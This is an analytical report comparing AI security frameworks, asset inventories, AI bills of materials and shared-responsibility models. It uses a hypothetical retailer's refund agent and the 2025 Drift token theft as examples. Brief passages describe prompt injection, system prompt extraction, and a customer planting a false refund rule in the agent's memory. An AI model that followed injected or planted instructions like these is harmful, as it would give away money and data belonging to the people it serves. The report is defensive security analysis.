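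In May, Zeltser and Yu placed prompt injection under both AI Orchestration Tools and Runtime AI Data for all four lists. This is reasonable, because those rows hold the system prompt and the retrieved text. However, they did not place it under AI Model for any of the lists, although the attack exploits a weakness in the model. The customer records that the attacker wants are ordinary data, which they leave to the older Cyber Defense Matrix.

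An attack can therefore arrive through one asset, exploit a weakness in another and damage a third. Zeltser and Yu list ATLAS techniques by the asset class "most directly affected", which could mean any of the three. A company that uses the rows to decide where to place defences might put a filter on the retrieval store and never ask its model provider how well the model resists injection.

They also note that ATLAS tactics belong in the grid's cells, under Identify, Protect and Detect, rather than in its rows. This makes sense because knowing how an attack works mainly helps a team test for it, block it or notice it. But the crosswalk lists the techniques only by row, so a reader still has to choose the function. It also omits RAG Poisoning (T0070), which had already been in ATLAS for over a year and fits the runtime data row better than anything listed there.

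### Checking the entries

The ATLAS part of the May crosswalk cites 15 different technique numbers. Compared with MITRE's July data, five have the current name and four have an outdated or narrower one, such as "ML Supply Chain Compromise". One number, T0019, no longer exists. The other five have labels that describe a different attack:

| Number | Label in the crosswalk | MITRE's name |
|---|---|---|
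| T0006 | Adversarial ML Attack | Active Scanning |
| T0034 | Model Inversion Attack | Cost Harvesting |
| T0053 | Compromised ML Software Dependencies | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| T0056 | Embedding Inversion Attack | Extract LLM System Prompt |
| T0057 | LLM Meta Prompt Extraction | LLM Data Leakage |

The T0034 error could lead a company to choose the wrong control. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data from the confidence scores that a model returns, so a company might stop returning them. In cost harvesting, the attacker runs up the victim's bill with many or expensive requests, so a company would cap usage. The correct ATLAS entry for inversion is T0024.001.

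The T0053 error is less serious because only the label is wrong. Zeltser and Yu correctly put the number in the row for agent identities, but they labeled it "unauthorized tool invocation", which is roughly but not exactly what T0053 means.

At least some of these mistakes are not due to the crosswalk's age. T0006 was already named "Active Scanning" in version 5.1.0 of *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the ATLAS data file from late 2025. T0053 was previously named "LLM Plugin Compromise", so the crosswalk's label matches neither the old name nor the new one.

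The crosswalk also mixes two editions of the OWASP list for language models. Zeltser and Yu cite "LLM02 Insecure Output Handling" for orchestration tools and "LLM05 Improper Output Handling" for runtime data and agent identities, but these are the same risk. It was second in an earlier edition, and the 2025 edition renamed it and moved it to fifth. Second place in the 2025 edition belongs to Sensitive Information Disclosure, which the crosswalk omits, although the leak of the customer list is a clear example of it. All ten numbers are present, so a quick check for completeness would miss the omission.

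The agentic list has the most mismatches:

| Number | Label in the crosswalk | OWASP's list for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation | Agent Goal Hijack |
| 2 | Compromised AI Model | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| 3 | Identity and Authorization Exploitation | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| 4 | Excessive Autonomy | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Context Manipulation and Memory Poisoning | Unexpected Code Execution |
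| 6 | Resource Oversubscription | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| 7 | Prompt Injection | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| 8 | Misuse of Tool Calls | Cascading Failures |
| 9 | Unexpected Code Execution | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| 10 | Trust Boundary Violations | Rogue Agents |

Only the first and third labels match OWASP's in substance. Tool misuse, memory poisoning and unexpected code execution appear on OWASP's list under different numbers, and the other five labels have no direct counterpart there. Five of OWASP's risks are missing from the crosswalk, so a company that runs several agents would find nothing in it about insecure communication between them.

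The rows are often still correct despite these errors. Memory poisoning, for example, belongs with runtime data whatever its number is. A company that used the crosswalk only to see which assets attackers target would mostly get sensible answers, but if it used the crosswalk to fill in an audit form with a reference number for each risk, many of the numbers would be wrong.

### Coverage and equivalence

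A crosswalk can show whether each list has an entry for each kind of asset. In May, every row of the AI Defense Matrix had at least one entry from all four lists. This supports the claim that the eight rows can accommodate the major lists, but less strongly than it appears to, because Zeltser and Yu sometimes filled a gap with their own words. For AI-generated code, they wrote "hallucinated-package injection" with no ATLAS number, although MITRE has had a matching technique, Publish Hallucinated Entities (T0060), since March 2025.

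Coverage also depends on the length of the lists. An OWASP top ten omits risks ranked below tenth, so an asset with few entries may still face serious threats.

Two entries in the same row needn't be equivalent. OWASP's Excessive Agency and MITRE's AI Agent Tool Invocation both belong with agent identities, but Excessive Agency is a condition, in which an agent has more power than it needs, while AI Agent Tool Invocation is something an attacker does with whatever power the agent has. If the company tests whether an attacker can make the assistant delete a customer record, and the attack fails, the result covers only that tool. The company can't rule out Excessive Agency, because the assistant may hold other permissions that nobody tested.

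The crosswalk also separates entries that are nearly equivalent. OWASP's Unbounded Consumption and MITRE's Cost Harvesting (T0034) both cover requests that run up a victim's costs, and MITRE cites the OWASP list in one of its variants of the technique. The May crosswalk puts Unbounded Consumption in the rows for orchestration tools and gateways, but puts Cost Harvesting in the row for models because T0034 is mislabeled. Someone comparing the two lists through the matrix would conclude that these entries describe different problems.

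Sometimes the lists divide the subject differently. Data and Model Poisoning appears in three rows of the AI Defense Matrix crosswalk, although the crosswalk states that each risk on the OWASP language model list maps to one or two. Relabeling would not produce a one-to-one match, because OWASP treats poisoned data and poisoned models as one risk, while Zeltser and Yu have a row for each. They also include the platform row, since poisoning can happen through the platform too.

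### Why mappings go stale

OWASP numbers risks by rank, so the numbers change meaning when the ranking changes. OWASP adds the year, as in "LLM02:2025", which prevents confusion as long as people copy it. Zeltser and Yu left the year out, so their "LLM02" could refer to either of two risks.

MITRE's technique numbers are more stable than its technique names. T0053 kept its number when MITRE renamed it in 2025, so a crosswalk that cites the number still leads to the right page. But MITRE also removes entries. It now lists poisoned datasets as a variant of a newer technique, T0115, and references to the old entry, T0019, no longer work. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, and that a recent phase of work added or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A crosswalk updated twice a year will therefore fall several releases behind between updates.

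Even MITRE has trouble keeping its own lists consistent. In the July data, T0020 still appears as "Poison Training Data" in the entry on compromised data, although its name is now "Training Data Poisoning". ATLAS also links many of its entries to ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) records that MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April. Three months later, ATLAS still had a Defense Evasion tactic, linked to the ATT&CK number that now belongs to Stealth. SCYTHE, a security vendor, warns that every coverage map that cites the old tactic now needs to cite one of the two new ones.

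NIST's new draft will require similar work. It moves the taxonomy to a new publication series, as SP 2400-102, and refers to AI systems as "SI systems", so a search for "AI agent" may miss the relevant entries. The January outline of the control overlays, which build on this taxonomy, predates the index of attacks on agents, so the two agent overlays will presumably have to reflect the new entries.

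Maintainers can automate part of the upkeep. MITRE publishes ATLAS as a data file, and Zeltser and Yu publish their crosswalk in formats that software can read. After every monthly release, a short script could compare the label beside each number with MITRE's current name. It would have flagged ten of the 15 numbers in the May crosswalk when checked against the July data. Someone who understands the attack would still have to judge whether each technique is in the right row.

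## How finely each framework divides the same AI system

Sorting the parts of one real system into each framework's categories helps show how finely each framework divides it, which a crosswalk doesn't show.

Suppose an online retailer runs a support agent that answers customers' messages and issues refunds. A hosted language model, rented by the retailer, writes the replies. The retailer also runs its own small classifier, trained on past support tickets, to decide which messages need a person. The agent follows a system prompt, searches a retrieval store of product and returns information, and keeps a memory of returning customers. A connector supplied by the order system's maker lets the agent look up orders, and a credential lets it issue refunds. A gateway checks traffic between the agent and the hosted model, and a server with graphics processors (GPUs) runs the classifier. The retailer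 keeps logs of the conversations and will train the next classifier on them. An AI tool wrote the code that calculates refund amounts.

### Twelve parts in five frameworks

The Cyber AI Profile has no asset classes of its own, so its column below gives the inventory row where the retailer would list each part. Google's column uses the twelve components of its risk map and the four parts of its agent extension, and ENISA's uses the individual entries on its list. A part belongs to a class if the class's definition covers it, even if the definition doesn't name it. The placements are judgements, and a question mark shows a loose fit.

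| Part | Cyber AI Profile | AI Defense Matrix | Google | Databricks | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Suppliers' services | AI Model | The model | Models | Trained models |
| Classifier weights | Software | AI Model | The model | Models | Model parameters |
| Training set of tickets | Data | Training Data | Training data | Datasets | Training data |
| System prompt | None | AI Coding and Orchestration Tools | Application and perception | Serving and inference requests (?) | None |
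| Retrieval store | Data | Runtime AI Data | Orchestration | Raw data (?) | Data indexes (?) |
| Conversation logs | Data | Runtime AI Data | Data sources | Raw data | Raw data |
| Agent memory | Data | Runtime AI Data | Orchestration | Agentic AI | None |
| Order connector | Software | AI Coding and Orchestration Tools | Orchestration | Agentic AI | Software libraries (?) |
| Refund credential | Software | AI Agent Identities | None | Agentic AI | None |
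| Model gateway | Software | AI Traffic | Input handling (?) | Serving and inference requests | Monitoring tools (?) |
| GPU server | Hardware | AI-Workload Platforms | Model serving | Serving and inference requests | Processors |
| AI-written code | Software | AI-Generated Code | Application | None | None |

| Framework | Distinct classes used | Parts that share a class | Parts with no place |
|---|---|---|---|
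| Cyber AI Profile | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| AI Defense Matrix | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Google | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Databricks | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| ENISA | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The AI Defense Matrix is the only framework with a place for every part, but the example favours it by including a gateway and AI-written code, which both have rows in the matrix. If the retailer also had a validation set and a data scientist, ENISA would have an exact entry for each. Zeltser and Yu would presumably put the validation set under Training Data and the data scientist in the older Cyber Defense Matrix.

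ENISA's result is the least certain. Without the three loose fits, seven of the twelve parts would have no place on its list. Databricks' result is more certain, because moving the retrieval store to datasets, or the system prompt to agentic AI, would not change any of the three counts. Databricks also divides the subject more finely than its components suggest, listing 35 separate risks under agentic AI alone.

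The Cyber AI Profile's count is generous because it includes the refund credential, although the profile's inventory rows name keys only under Defend.

The logs have a place on Google's and ENISA's lists only because the retailer will train a model on them. If the retailer kept them just to settle disputes, they would have no clear place on either list, even though they would contain the same customer details.

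### The system prompt

A framework could treat the system prompt in three ways. The prompt is text, so it could count as data. Developers write it and release it with the software, so it could count as code or configuration. It also contains business rules, such as the largest refund the agent may give without asking a person.

Megas and colleagues lean towards treating the prompt as configuration, again in the Defend column. Under PR.PS-01, on configuration management, they recommend versioning and tracking prompts, thresholds and guardrail rules. The Secure entry in the same row covers only the tracking of AI settings in general. Treating the prompt as configuration is useful because an attacker who changed the refund limit from 50 to 500 dollars would not break anything, and the retailer could notice the change only by comparing versions.

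Zeltser and Yu put the system prompt with orchestration tools, but their June 2026 crosswalk classifies attacks on it less consistently. It lists OWASP's System Prompt Leakage under orchestration tools and MITRE's Extract LLM System Prompt under Runtime AI Data, although both describe an outsider obtaining the prompt. The inconsistency is understandable because the attacker asks for the prompt through the chat, which is runtime data, while the prompt itself belongs to the developers. The June version does correct most of the wrong labels in the May version.

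### The agent's memory

Memory is stored like data, but the model may treat it as instructions. A customer could tell the agent to remember that their account qualifies for refunds without returns. If the agent saves that as a note, every later conversation with that customer starts from a false rule. Microsoft has observed many similar attempts on general-purpose AI assistants, using links that, when clicked, fill in a prompt telling the assistant to remember a recommendation.

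The conversation log might contain the same sentence. But people read the log and the model reads the memory, so a false log entry misleads an investigator, while a false memory entry changes what the agent does next. The AI Defense Matrix and the Cyber AI Profile put both in one class. The US research institute RAND also groups them in *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, whose title covers both with one measure. Deleting either protects customers' privacy, but after an attack the retailer would want to delete the memory quickly and keep the log as evidence.

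### The refund credential

The refund credential involves three things that the retailer can change separately. The key is the string that proves the agent's identity, the account is the identity itself, and the permission, which the order system records, allows refunds. If a thief copies the key, the retailer replaces it. Replacing the key does not help when a customer talks the agent into an undeserved refund, so in that case the retailer has to narrow the permission, for instance with a daily limit.

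Zeltser and Yu considered a row for service accounts and keys but rejected it because "agent credentials are inseparable from agent identity". That is true of an agent with one key, but the retailer's agent could use one key to read orders and another to issue refunds, and IT could revoke the second while the agent kept answering questions. Their Respond cell lists revoking credentials and quarantining the agent as separate actions.

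Megas and colleagues cover the credential in detail outside the inventory. In a general note under PR.AA-05, they recommend giving agents only the permissions their role requires. Under PR.AA-03, they advise treating an agent's credentials with the same precautions as those of privileged users, meaning staff with unusually wide access. But they give this advice in the Defend column, while in the Secure column they write that standard practices apply. The refund agent can spend the company's money, so it needs these precautions as much as a defensive agent does.

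### Fifty fields in a bill of materials

An AI bill of materials divides a system much more finely than any of the five frameworks, because it records individual facts about each component. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and the data they depend on.

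The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large economies, agreed on minimum contents in May 2026. Its list is voluntary and has 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata about the list itself | 10 | Author, date, digital signature |
| System | 9 | Components, data flow, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash value, training methods |
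| Datasets | 10 | Provenance, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Controls, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security metrics, uptime |

The retailer could fill in all 13 model fields for the classifier. The hash value is a checksum of the weights file, which the retailer does not have for the hosted model, so the G7 guidance is to record the hash as unknown.

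This level of detail helps when someone discovers a flaw in a component. Suppose the retailer started its classifier from a free model and researchers later found a backdoor in that model. The description field records a model's lineage, so a search would find the affected classifier at once. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, cites shorter response times as a benefit of these lists.

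Yet the G7 list has no element for the system prompt, the agent's memory or its credentials. It covers conversation logs only indirectly, through a link to documentation on how the system uses data. The working group considered including a system's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may handle autonomy through other rules. The list would include the order system's interface, but it need not show whether the agent can only look up orders or can also pay out money.

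In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with 17 partner agencies, updated what an SBOM should contain for software in general. CISA applies these elements to AI software too, but the document doesn't cover AI-specific additions. An AI system's SBOM should therefore contain both the general elements and the AI-specific ones.

Two common file formats can hold this information. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has separate profiles for AI and for datasets. CycloneDX, from OWASP, describes a model as a component with its own type. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for a tool that scores these files, maps a German government list to CycloneDX fields. In this mapping, a model is a "machine-learning-model" component with a model card that documents its training and use, and a training dataset is a "data" component. The score measures how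 completely the author described the components in the file, so it wouldn't reveal a retrieval store that the author forgot to list.

### One asset at five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, takes the opposite approach. It concerns one asset, the weights of advanced models, and divides the protection instead. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. The RAND team estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one and defined five security levels (SL), each strong enough to stop a more capable attacker:

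- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets.
- SL3: criminal groups and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the world's most capable state hacking organisations.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those same organisations.

This covers almost nothing for the retailer. The provider holds the hosted model's weights, and foreign intelligence services are unlikely to want a classifier that sorts complaints about late parcels. The report's method is still useful because it ties the strength of protection to a named kind of attacker. The five frameworks in the table sort assets or outcomes without doing this, so a retailer can mark a cell of the AI Defense Matrix as "covered" without specifying which attackers its measures would stop.

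Most of the later work concerns SL5. In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, the report's lead author proposed a national effort to reach it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip makers and national security who are writing a roadmap and a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of an SL5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. They argue that developers of frontier AI need data centre standards that can be updated and that let researchers stay productive.

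RAND has also extended the levels to a second asset, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to attack these insights and again defines five levels. Weights are a file that a company can lock away in one place, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The main defence is therefore to limit how much any one person knows. At the two highest levels, this could mean isolated buildings and limits on staff travel and remote work.

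The extension to insights shows that the method depends on agreement about what the asset is. The five levels work well for weights because everyone can agree on that. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which ideas deserve protection.

### A rule for splitting assets

Neither 50 fields nor one asset suits the retailer, which needs a rule for how far to divide. One candidate is that two assets need separate entries when losing them calls for different action by different people. "Losing" here includes theft and tampering as well as destruction. In a medium-sized retailer, the rule might group the twelve parts like this:

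| Who acts | Parts | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | System prompt, memory, order connector, AI-written code | Restore an earlier version, wipe it or switch it off |
| Data scientists | Classifier weights, training set | Retrain from a clean copy |
| Infrastructure team | Gateway, GPU server | Switch to a spare |
| Identity team | Refund credential | Revoke and replace it |
| Supplier manager | Hosted language model | Change provider, or send customers to staff |
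| Editors of the help pages | Retrieval store | Remove false documents and rebuild it |
| Privacy officer | Conversation logs | Notify customers |

The rule is useful because each of the seven entries has someone to contact. It removes distinctions that make no practical difference, such as ENISA's overlapping entries for one model file, and divides the AI Model row of the AI Defense Matrix into rented and self-run models. It also supports treating AI-written code like any other code, because the same developers would withdraw it in the same way.

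Zeltser and Yu's rule for combining assets is similar but concerns defence before an attack, and it splits assets if either the team or the tools differ. The candidate rule splits them only if both the action and the people differ, so it merges more. Its worst result is grouping the agent's memory with the system prompt because developers would repair both. The two need different protection, since customers can influence the memory by chatting but can't edit the system prompt.

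The rule is also hard to apply because one asset can be compromised in several ways. If someone steals the training set, the privacy officer has to tell the customers whose tickets were in it, but if someone poisons it, the data scientists have to clean it. Followed strictly, the rule would list the training set twice.

The result also depends on the organisation. In a company with one technical employee, every part has the same person to call, so the rule would produce a single entry. A published framework's classes can't vary in this way, because companies and their suppliers need the same classes to exchange information. The foreword to Yu's book on the older matrix makes a related argument for fixed, mutually exclusive classes, which force a buyer to work out what a product does and what it acts on.

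Finally, the rule is of little use where no action after a loss would help. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a frontier model's weights. For such an asset, nearly everything depends on how well the company protected it beforehand, which RAND's levels measure.

The rule therefore works better for splitting rows than for merging them. The retailer could start from the eight rows of the AI Defense Matrix and split a row wherever different people would have to act differently, without combining any. That would split AI Model in two and Runtime AI Data in three, giving eleven entries. This is only one fewer than the system's twelve parts, but the list would grow slowly. If the retailer added a second agent for its warehouse, most of that agent's parts would fit into entries that someone already looks after.

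## Who is made responsible: teams, companies and customers

The retailer now has someone to call for each entry in its inventory, but the inventory does not show what that person answers for. "Owner" can mean three things:

- The *risk owner* decides whether the organisation will live with a risk. For the support agent, this might be the head of customer service, who agreed that it could issue refunds without asking anyone.
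- The *control operator* does the work that reduces the risk, such as the identity team that sets a daily limit on refunds.
- The *liable party* bears the legal and financial consequences. Towards its customers, this is usually the retailer itself.

If the identity team wants a limit of $50 and the head of customer service wants $500, an inventory entry that reads only "owner: identity team" does not show whose view should prevail. Liability is a separate matter, because a company cannot assign it in a spreadsheet. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) cites an airline whose chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement fares. A Canadian court made the airline pay the customer $812.02.

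CoSAI comes closest to separating the three meanings. In one of its exercises, an organisation names, for each risk, a primary risk owner, the people who put the control in place, someone who verifies it, and an authority who may accept the risk. CoSAI leaves liability to contracts and the law.

### What the other frameworks assume

Most of the other frameworks deal mainly with the control operator. Zeltser and Yu group assets by the team that defends them, so each row of the AI Defense Matrix indicates who runs its controls. They assume the organization already has a risk owner. In his article for the SANS Institute, Zeltser addresses "the person accountable for AI risk in your organization" and offers to show them who owns each control.

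The Cloud Security Alliance and ETSI assign duties to companies along the supply chain, and Google divides risks between creators and consumers. These divisions also mostly assign work rather than legal liability. A company that neglects a duty in a voluntary standard is liable only under a contract or a law.

The Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.) lets each organisation choose who is accountable. That suits a profile meant for both hospitals and shops, but it doesn't help much when two companies disagree about which of them is responsible.

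### From a finished product to a trained model

Cloud providers have for years handled disagreements over who is responsible for security through *shared-responsibility models*, which give the provider more responsibility as the service becomes more complete. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a customer who rents bare machines looks after the operating systems and applications, while one who rents ready-made software does not. Every customer remains responsible for its data, user accounts, devices and settings.

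The *AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies this idea to generative AI. Its five scopes are ordered by how much of the model and its data the customer owns.

| Scope | Example | Main duties for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public AI service | An employee asks a chatbot for marketing ideas | Keep proprietary data out, since the provider may use it to improve its models |
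| 2. Business software with AI features | A scheduling program drafts agendas | Negotiate data protections and an opt-out from training |
| 3. Own application on a rented model | A support chatbot searches company documents | Analyse threats such as prompt injection, and filter data before the model receives it |
| 4. Fine-tuned model | A hospital adapts a model to summarise patient records | Treat the model as being as sensitive as its most sensitive training data |
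| 5. Own model | A company trains a video model from scratch | Secure every part, and write terms for outside users |

The customer's responsibility grows most between scope 2 and scope 3, where it has to build defences as well as judge a supplier. AWS explains that a foundation model, unlike a database, has no access controls for the data inside it or the data in its input. The customer's application therefore has to check what each user may see before it passes any data to the model.

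The step to scope 4, fine-tuning a model, is easier to overlook. If a person exercises the right to erasure under European privacy law, a company can quickly delete their record from its retrieval store. But if it fine-tuned a model on that record, AWS says the only fully effective remedy is to remove the record from the training set and train again. Few companies will do that for one person, so fine-tuning on customer data creates a duty that may be too expensive to meet.

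One system can fall under several scopes. The retailer's agent is in scope 3 because it uses a hosted language model. The retailer's own classifier is closest to scope 5, although AWS wrote the scopes for generative models. The retailer would do better to record a scope for each model than one for the whole company.

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including the model's life cycle, the plugins and the safety systems. On its Azure AI platform, Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration. A customer that builds its own model on Microsoft's machines secures the model, the data and the application.

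Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products, because these require the least responsibility and expertise from the customer. This is reasonable advice for a small firm, though it also favours what Microsoft sells. The customer may still have as much to lose, since a finished product may connect to all of its data.

The division of responsibility is also unclear for prompt injection. Microsoft runs Copilot's safety systems, yet its training page lists prompt injection among the risks that customers need to address, through input validation, access controls and monitoring. The list covers finished products as well as platforms. A company that uses Copilot can restrict which documents Copilot reaches and watch for odd behaviour. It presumably cannot put its own filter between a retrieved document and Microsoft's model, so it has little control over input validation.

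### How agents change the division

AWS has a separate scheme for agents, which was new when Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, discussed it that December. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four scopes, illustrated by an assistant that arranges meetings:

1. It finds free times but cannot book anything.
2. It proposes a time and waits for a person's approval.
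3. It books the meeting itself when a person asks.
4. It notices in the notes of one meeting that people agreed to another, and sends the invitations without anyone asking.

The controls become stricter with each scope. A read-only account may be enough for the first, while the fourth needs constant monitoring and automatic containment. AWS does not divide these controls between companies, so the scheme helps a customer decide how much protection an agent needs but not who should provide it.

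Another limit of AWS's scopes is that two agents in the same scope can need very different restrictions. The retailer's refund agent belongs in scope 3, because a person starts each task and the agent then acts alone. In AWS's example that person is an employee arranging a meeting, but the person who asks the retailer for a refund may be a fraudster.

CoSAI divides responsibility according to six levels of agent autonomy. At the two lowest, where a person starts every action, the user or the user's organisation is accountable for what the agent does. At the middle two, where a person approves plans or supervises, accountability moves to the application developer, who has to build the approval steps or guardrails. At the top two, the developer shares accountability with the provider of the agent software. The organisation remains accountable for setting the boundaries within which a highly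 autonomous agent works.

Autonomy therefore moves accountability towards the makers, whereas in AWS's first matrix the customer takes on more duties as it builds more itself. CoSAI's shift benefits a company that buys an agent, but the retailer built its own, so it is both user and developer and has nobody to pass accountability to. Holding a maker accountable for an agent's behaviour also makes sense only up to a point, because the customer usually decides which of its systems the agent can enter.

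### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift, a chat agent that companies place on their websites, belongs to Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, the cloud service where they keep customer records and support cases. The connections used *OAuth tokens*, strings that let one program act inside another without a password. Anyone who copies a token can generally use it until it expires or someone revokes it.

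In August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many companies at once. The table combines the security firm Mandiant's findings, which Salesloft published in the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center*, with *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), written for Google's threat researchers.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
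|---|---|
| March–June | The attacker enters Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, downloads code and adds a guest user. |
| Later | The attacker enters Drift's cloud environment and takes the tokens for customers' connections. |
| 8–18 August | The attacker exports data from customers' Salesforce accounts and, on 9 August, reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. |
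| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens. |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token connected to Drift may be compromised, including those for other services. |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline. It returns on 16 September. |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News also reported that 22 had confirmed by early September that the theft affected them. That count may leave out companies that were affected but did not know it or had not announced it.

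The attacker took records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. Larsen and colleagues judged that the main aim was to find more credentials, because the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reported that the attacker first logged in on 12 August, spent several days studying how the company organised its records, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

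Other victims faced consequences for months. The food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026, and the attackers reportedly used data from the Drift theft. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), a security executive said that revoking Drift's tokens had closed the attackers' original route, but secrets inside the stolen data stay valid until each customer changes them.

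### Which asset failed, and who answers for it

According to published reports, the attackers used ordinary accounts and credentials and did not have to trick Drift's model. The assets that failed were Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's cloud environment and finally the tokens.

Zeltser and Yu would put the tokens under AI Agent Identities and treat Salesloft itself as a supplier risk. But their rule for adding a row requires an asset to need an AI-specific defence, and a similar theft in June 2026 suggests that the tokens did not. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that attackers entered Klue, a market intelligence platform, with a long-unused credential from an abandoned prototype. They planted code that collected customers' OAuth tokens, then queried the customers' Salesforce data. Narrow permissions, short-lived tokens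 and quick revocation protect against both attacks, whether or not the product includes a chatbot.

The schemes also disagree about who was answerable. The table below is a judgement based on their definitions.

| Scheme | Salesloft | A company that used Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | A supplier, whose duties the customer has to settle | Must already have decided who is accountable |
| AI Defense Matrix | A general supplier risk | The team that manages agent identities |
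| AI Controls Matrix | Application provider | AI customer |
| ETSI | Developer and system operator | Data custodian, for permissions on its records |
| Google | Model consumer | No role, unless it builds on models itself |
| CoSAI | Application developer | End user or organisation |
| Microsoft | Provider of a finished product | Keeps responsibility for data, accounts and settings |

CoSAI's rule of one accountable party does not settle who is accountable for a Drift token, which is both an integration and a means of access. One CoSAI table makes the application developer accountable for the security of integrations, and another makes the using organisation accountable for identity and access management.

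Both answers are partly right. Salesloft had to guard the tokens, since only it could secure its GitHub account. But the customers decided what the tokens could reach. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce, which significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic should come only from a known list of internet addresses, and the attacker used others. A customer that had accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses might have stopped the theft.

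Salesforce is missing from the table because it held the data but did not build or run the AI system. Yet it helped revoke the tokens and removed Drift from its app store, and in the Klue case it cut the app's connection to its service. The schemes mostly assign duties to companies that make or use AI, so they can leave out the company best placed to stop an attack.

The courts do not follow these role definitions either. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports a proposed class action on behalf of more than 72,000 people against both Salesloft and the property software company AppFolio, whose customers' data the breach allegedly exposed. *Salesforce Must Face Claims Over Customer Data Breach* (Rothauser, 2026) reports that a California judge largely refused to dismiss the case against Salesforce in a separate group of claims over stolen Allianz, Farmers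 and TransUnion data. Neither the complaint nor the ruling settles who will pay, but they show that claims can reach the vendor, the platform and the customer.

### Owners who cannot act

Naming an owner for an asset may help only if that person can inspect it, repair it or switch it off. Otherwise, naming one reassures the company without protecting the asset.

The Drift theft supports much of this argument. Cloudflare wrote that "we own the consequences" when attackers compromise the tools it chooses, but it had no say in how Salesloft stored tokens. It could have disconnected Drift at any time but had no reason to. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days after the theft from Cloudflare had ended, and Cloudflare heard about the incident three days after that. An owner therefore needs timely information as well as authority. Avalara's *Updated information regarding a security update for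 Salesloft Drift* explains that, even afterwards, the tax software company could not recreate exactly what the attacker had seen because Salesforce's logging did not allow it.

Who could cut off access also depended on how the customer had connected Drift. For OAuth connections, Salesloft invalidated all the affected tokens by changing its central keys. Customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to revoke that key in the other company's application. An inventory that listed "Drift" once, with a single owner, would have hidden this difference during the incident.

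Responsibility is harder to assign for a hosted model. Suppose the provider updates the retailer's language model, and the new version follows planted instructions more readily. The retailer's inventory lists the supplier manager as the model's owner, but that manager cannot examine the weights, retrain the model or even confirm what changed.

The argument holds if "owner" means control operator, because only the provider can make the model itself more resistant. In that case, the retailer should record the provider's name and a contact there. The argument fails for a risk owner, who can sensibly accept or refuse a risk that they cannot reduce. For example, the head of customer service can stop using the model, or let it answer questions but not issue refunds. Liability depends little on the ability to act, since an angry customer will sue the retailer no matter who trained the model.

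The retailer also controls everything around the model. AWS argues that a language model can be told to respect access limits but can't reliably enforce them. Ordinary software outside the agent should therefore enforce the limits on which tools and data the agent can use. If that software caps refunds at 50 dollars, a model that is easier to trick can still cost the retailer money, but no more than 50 dollars per refund. It would make sense to list the provider's model and the retailer's use of it as separate assets, with an owner for each.

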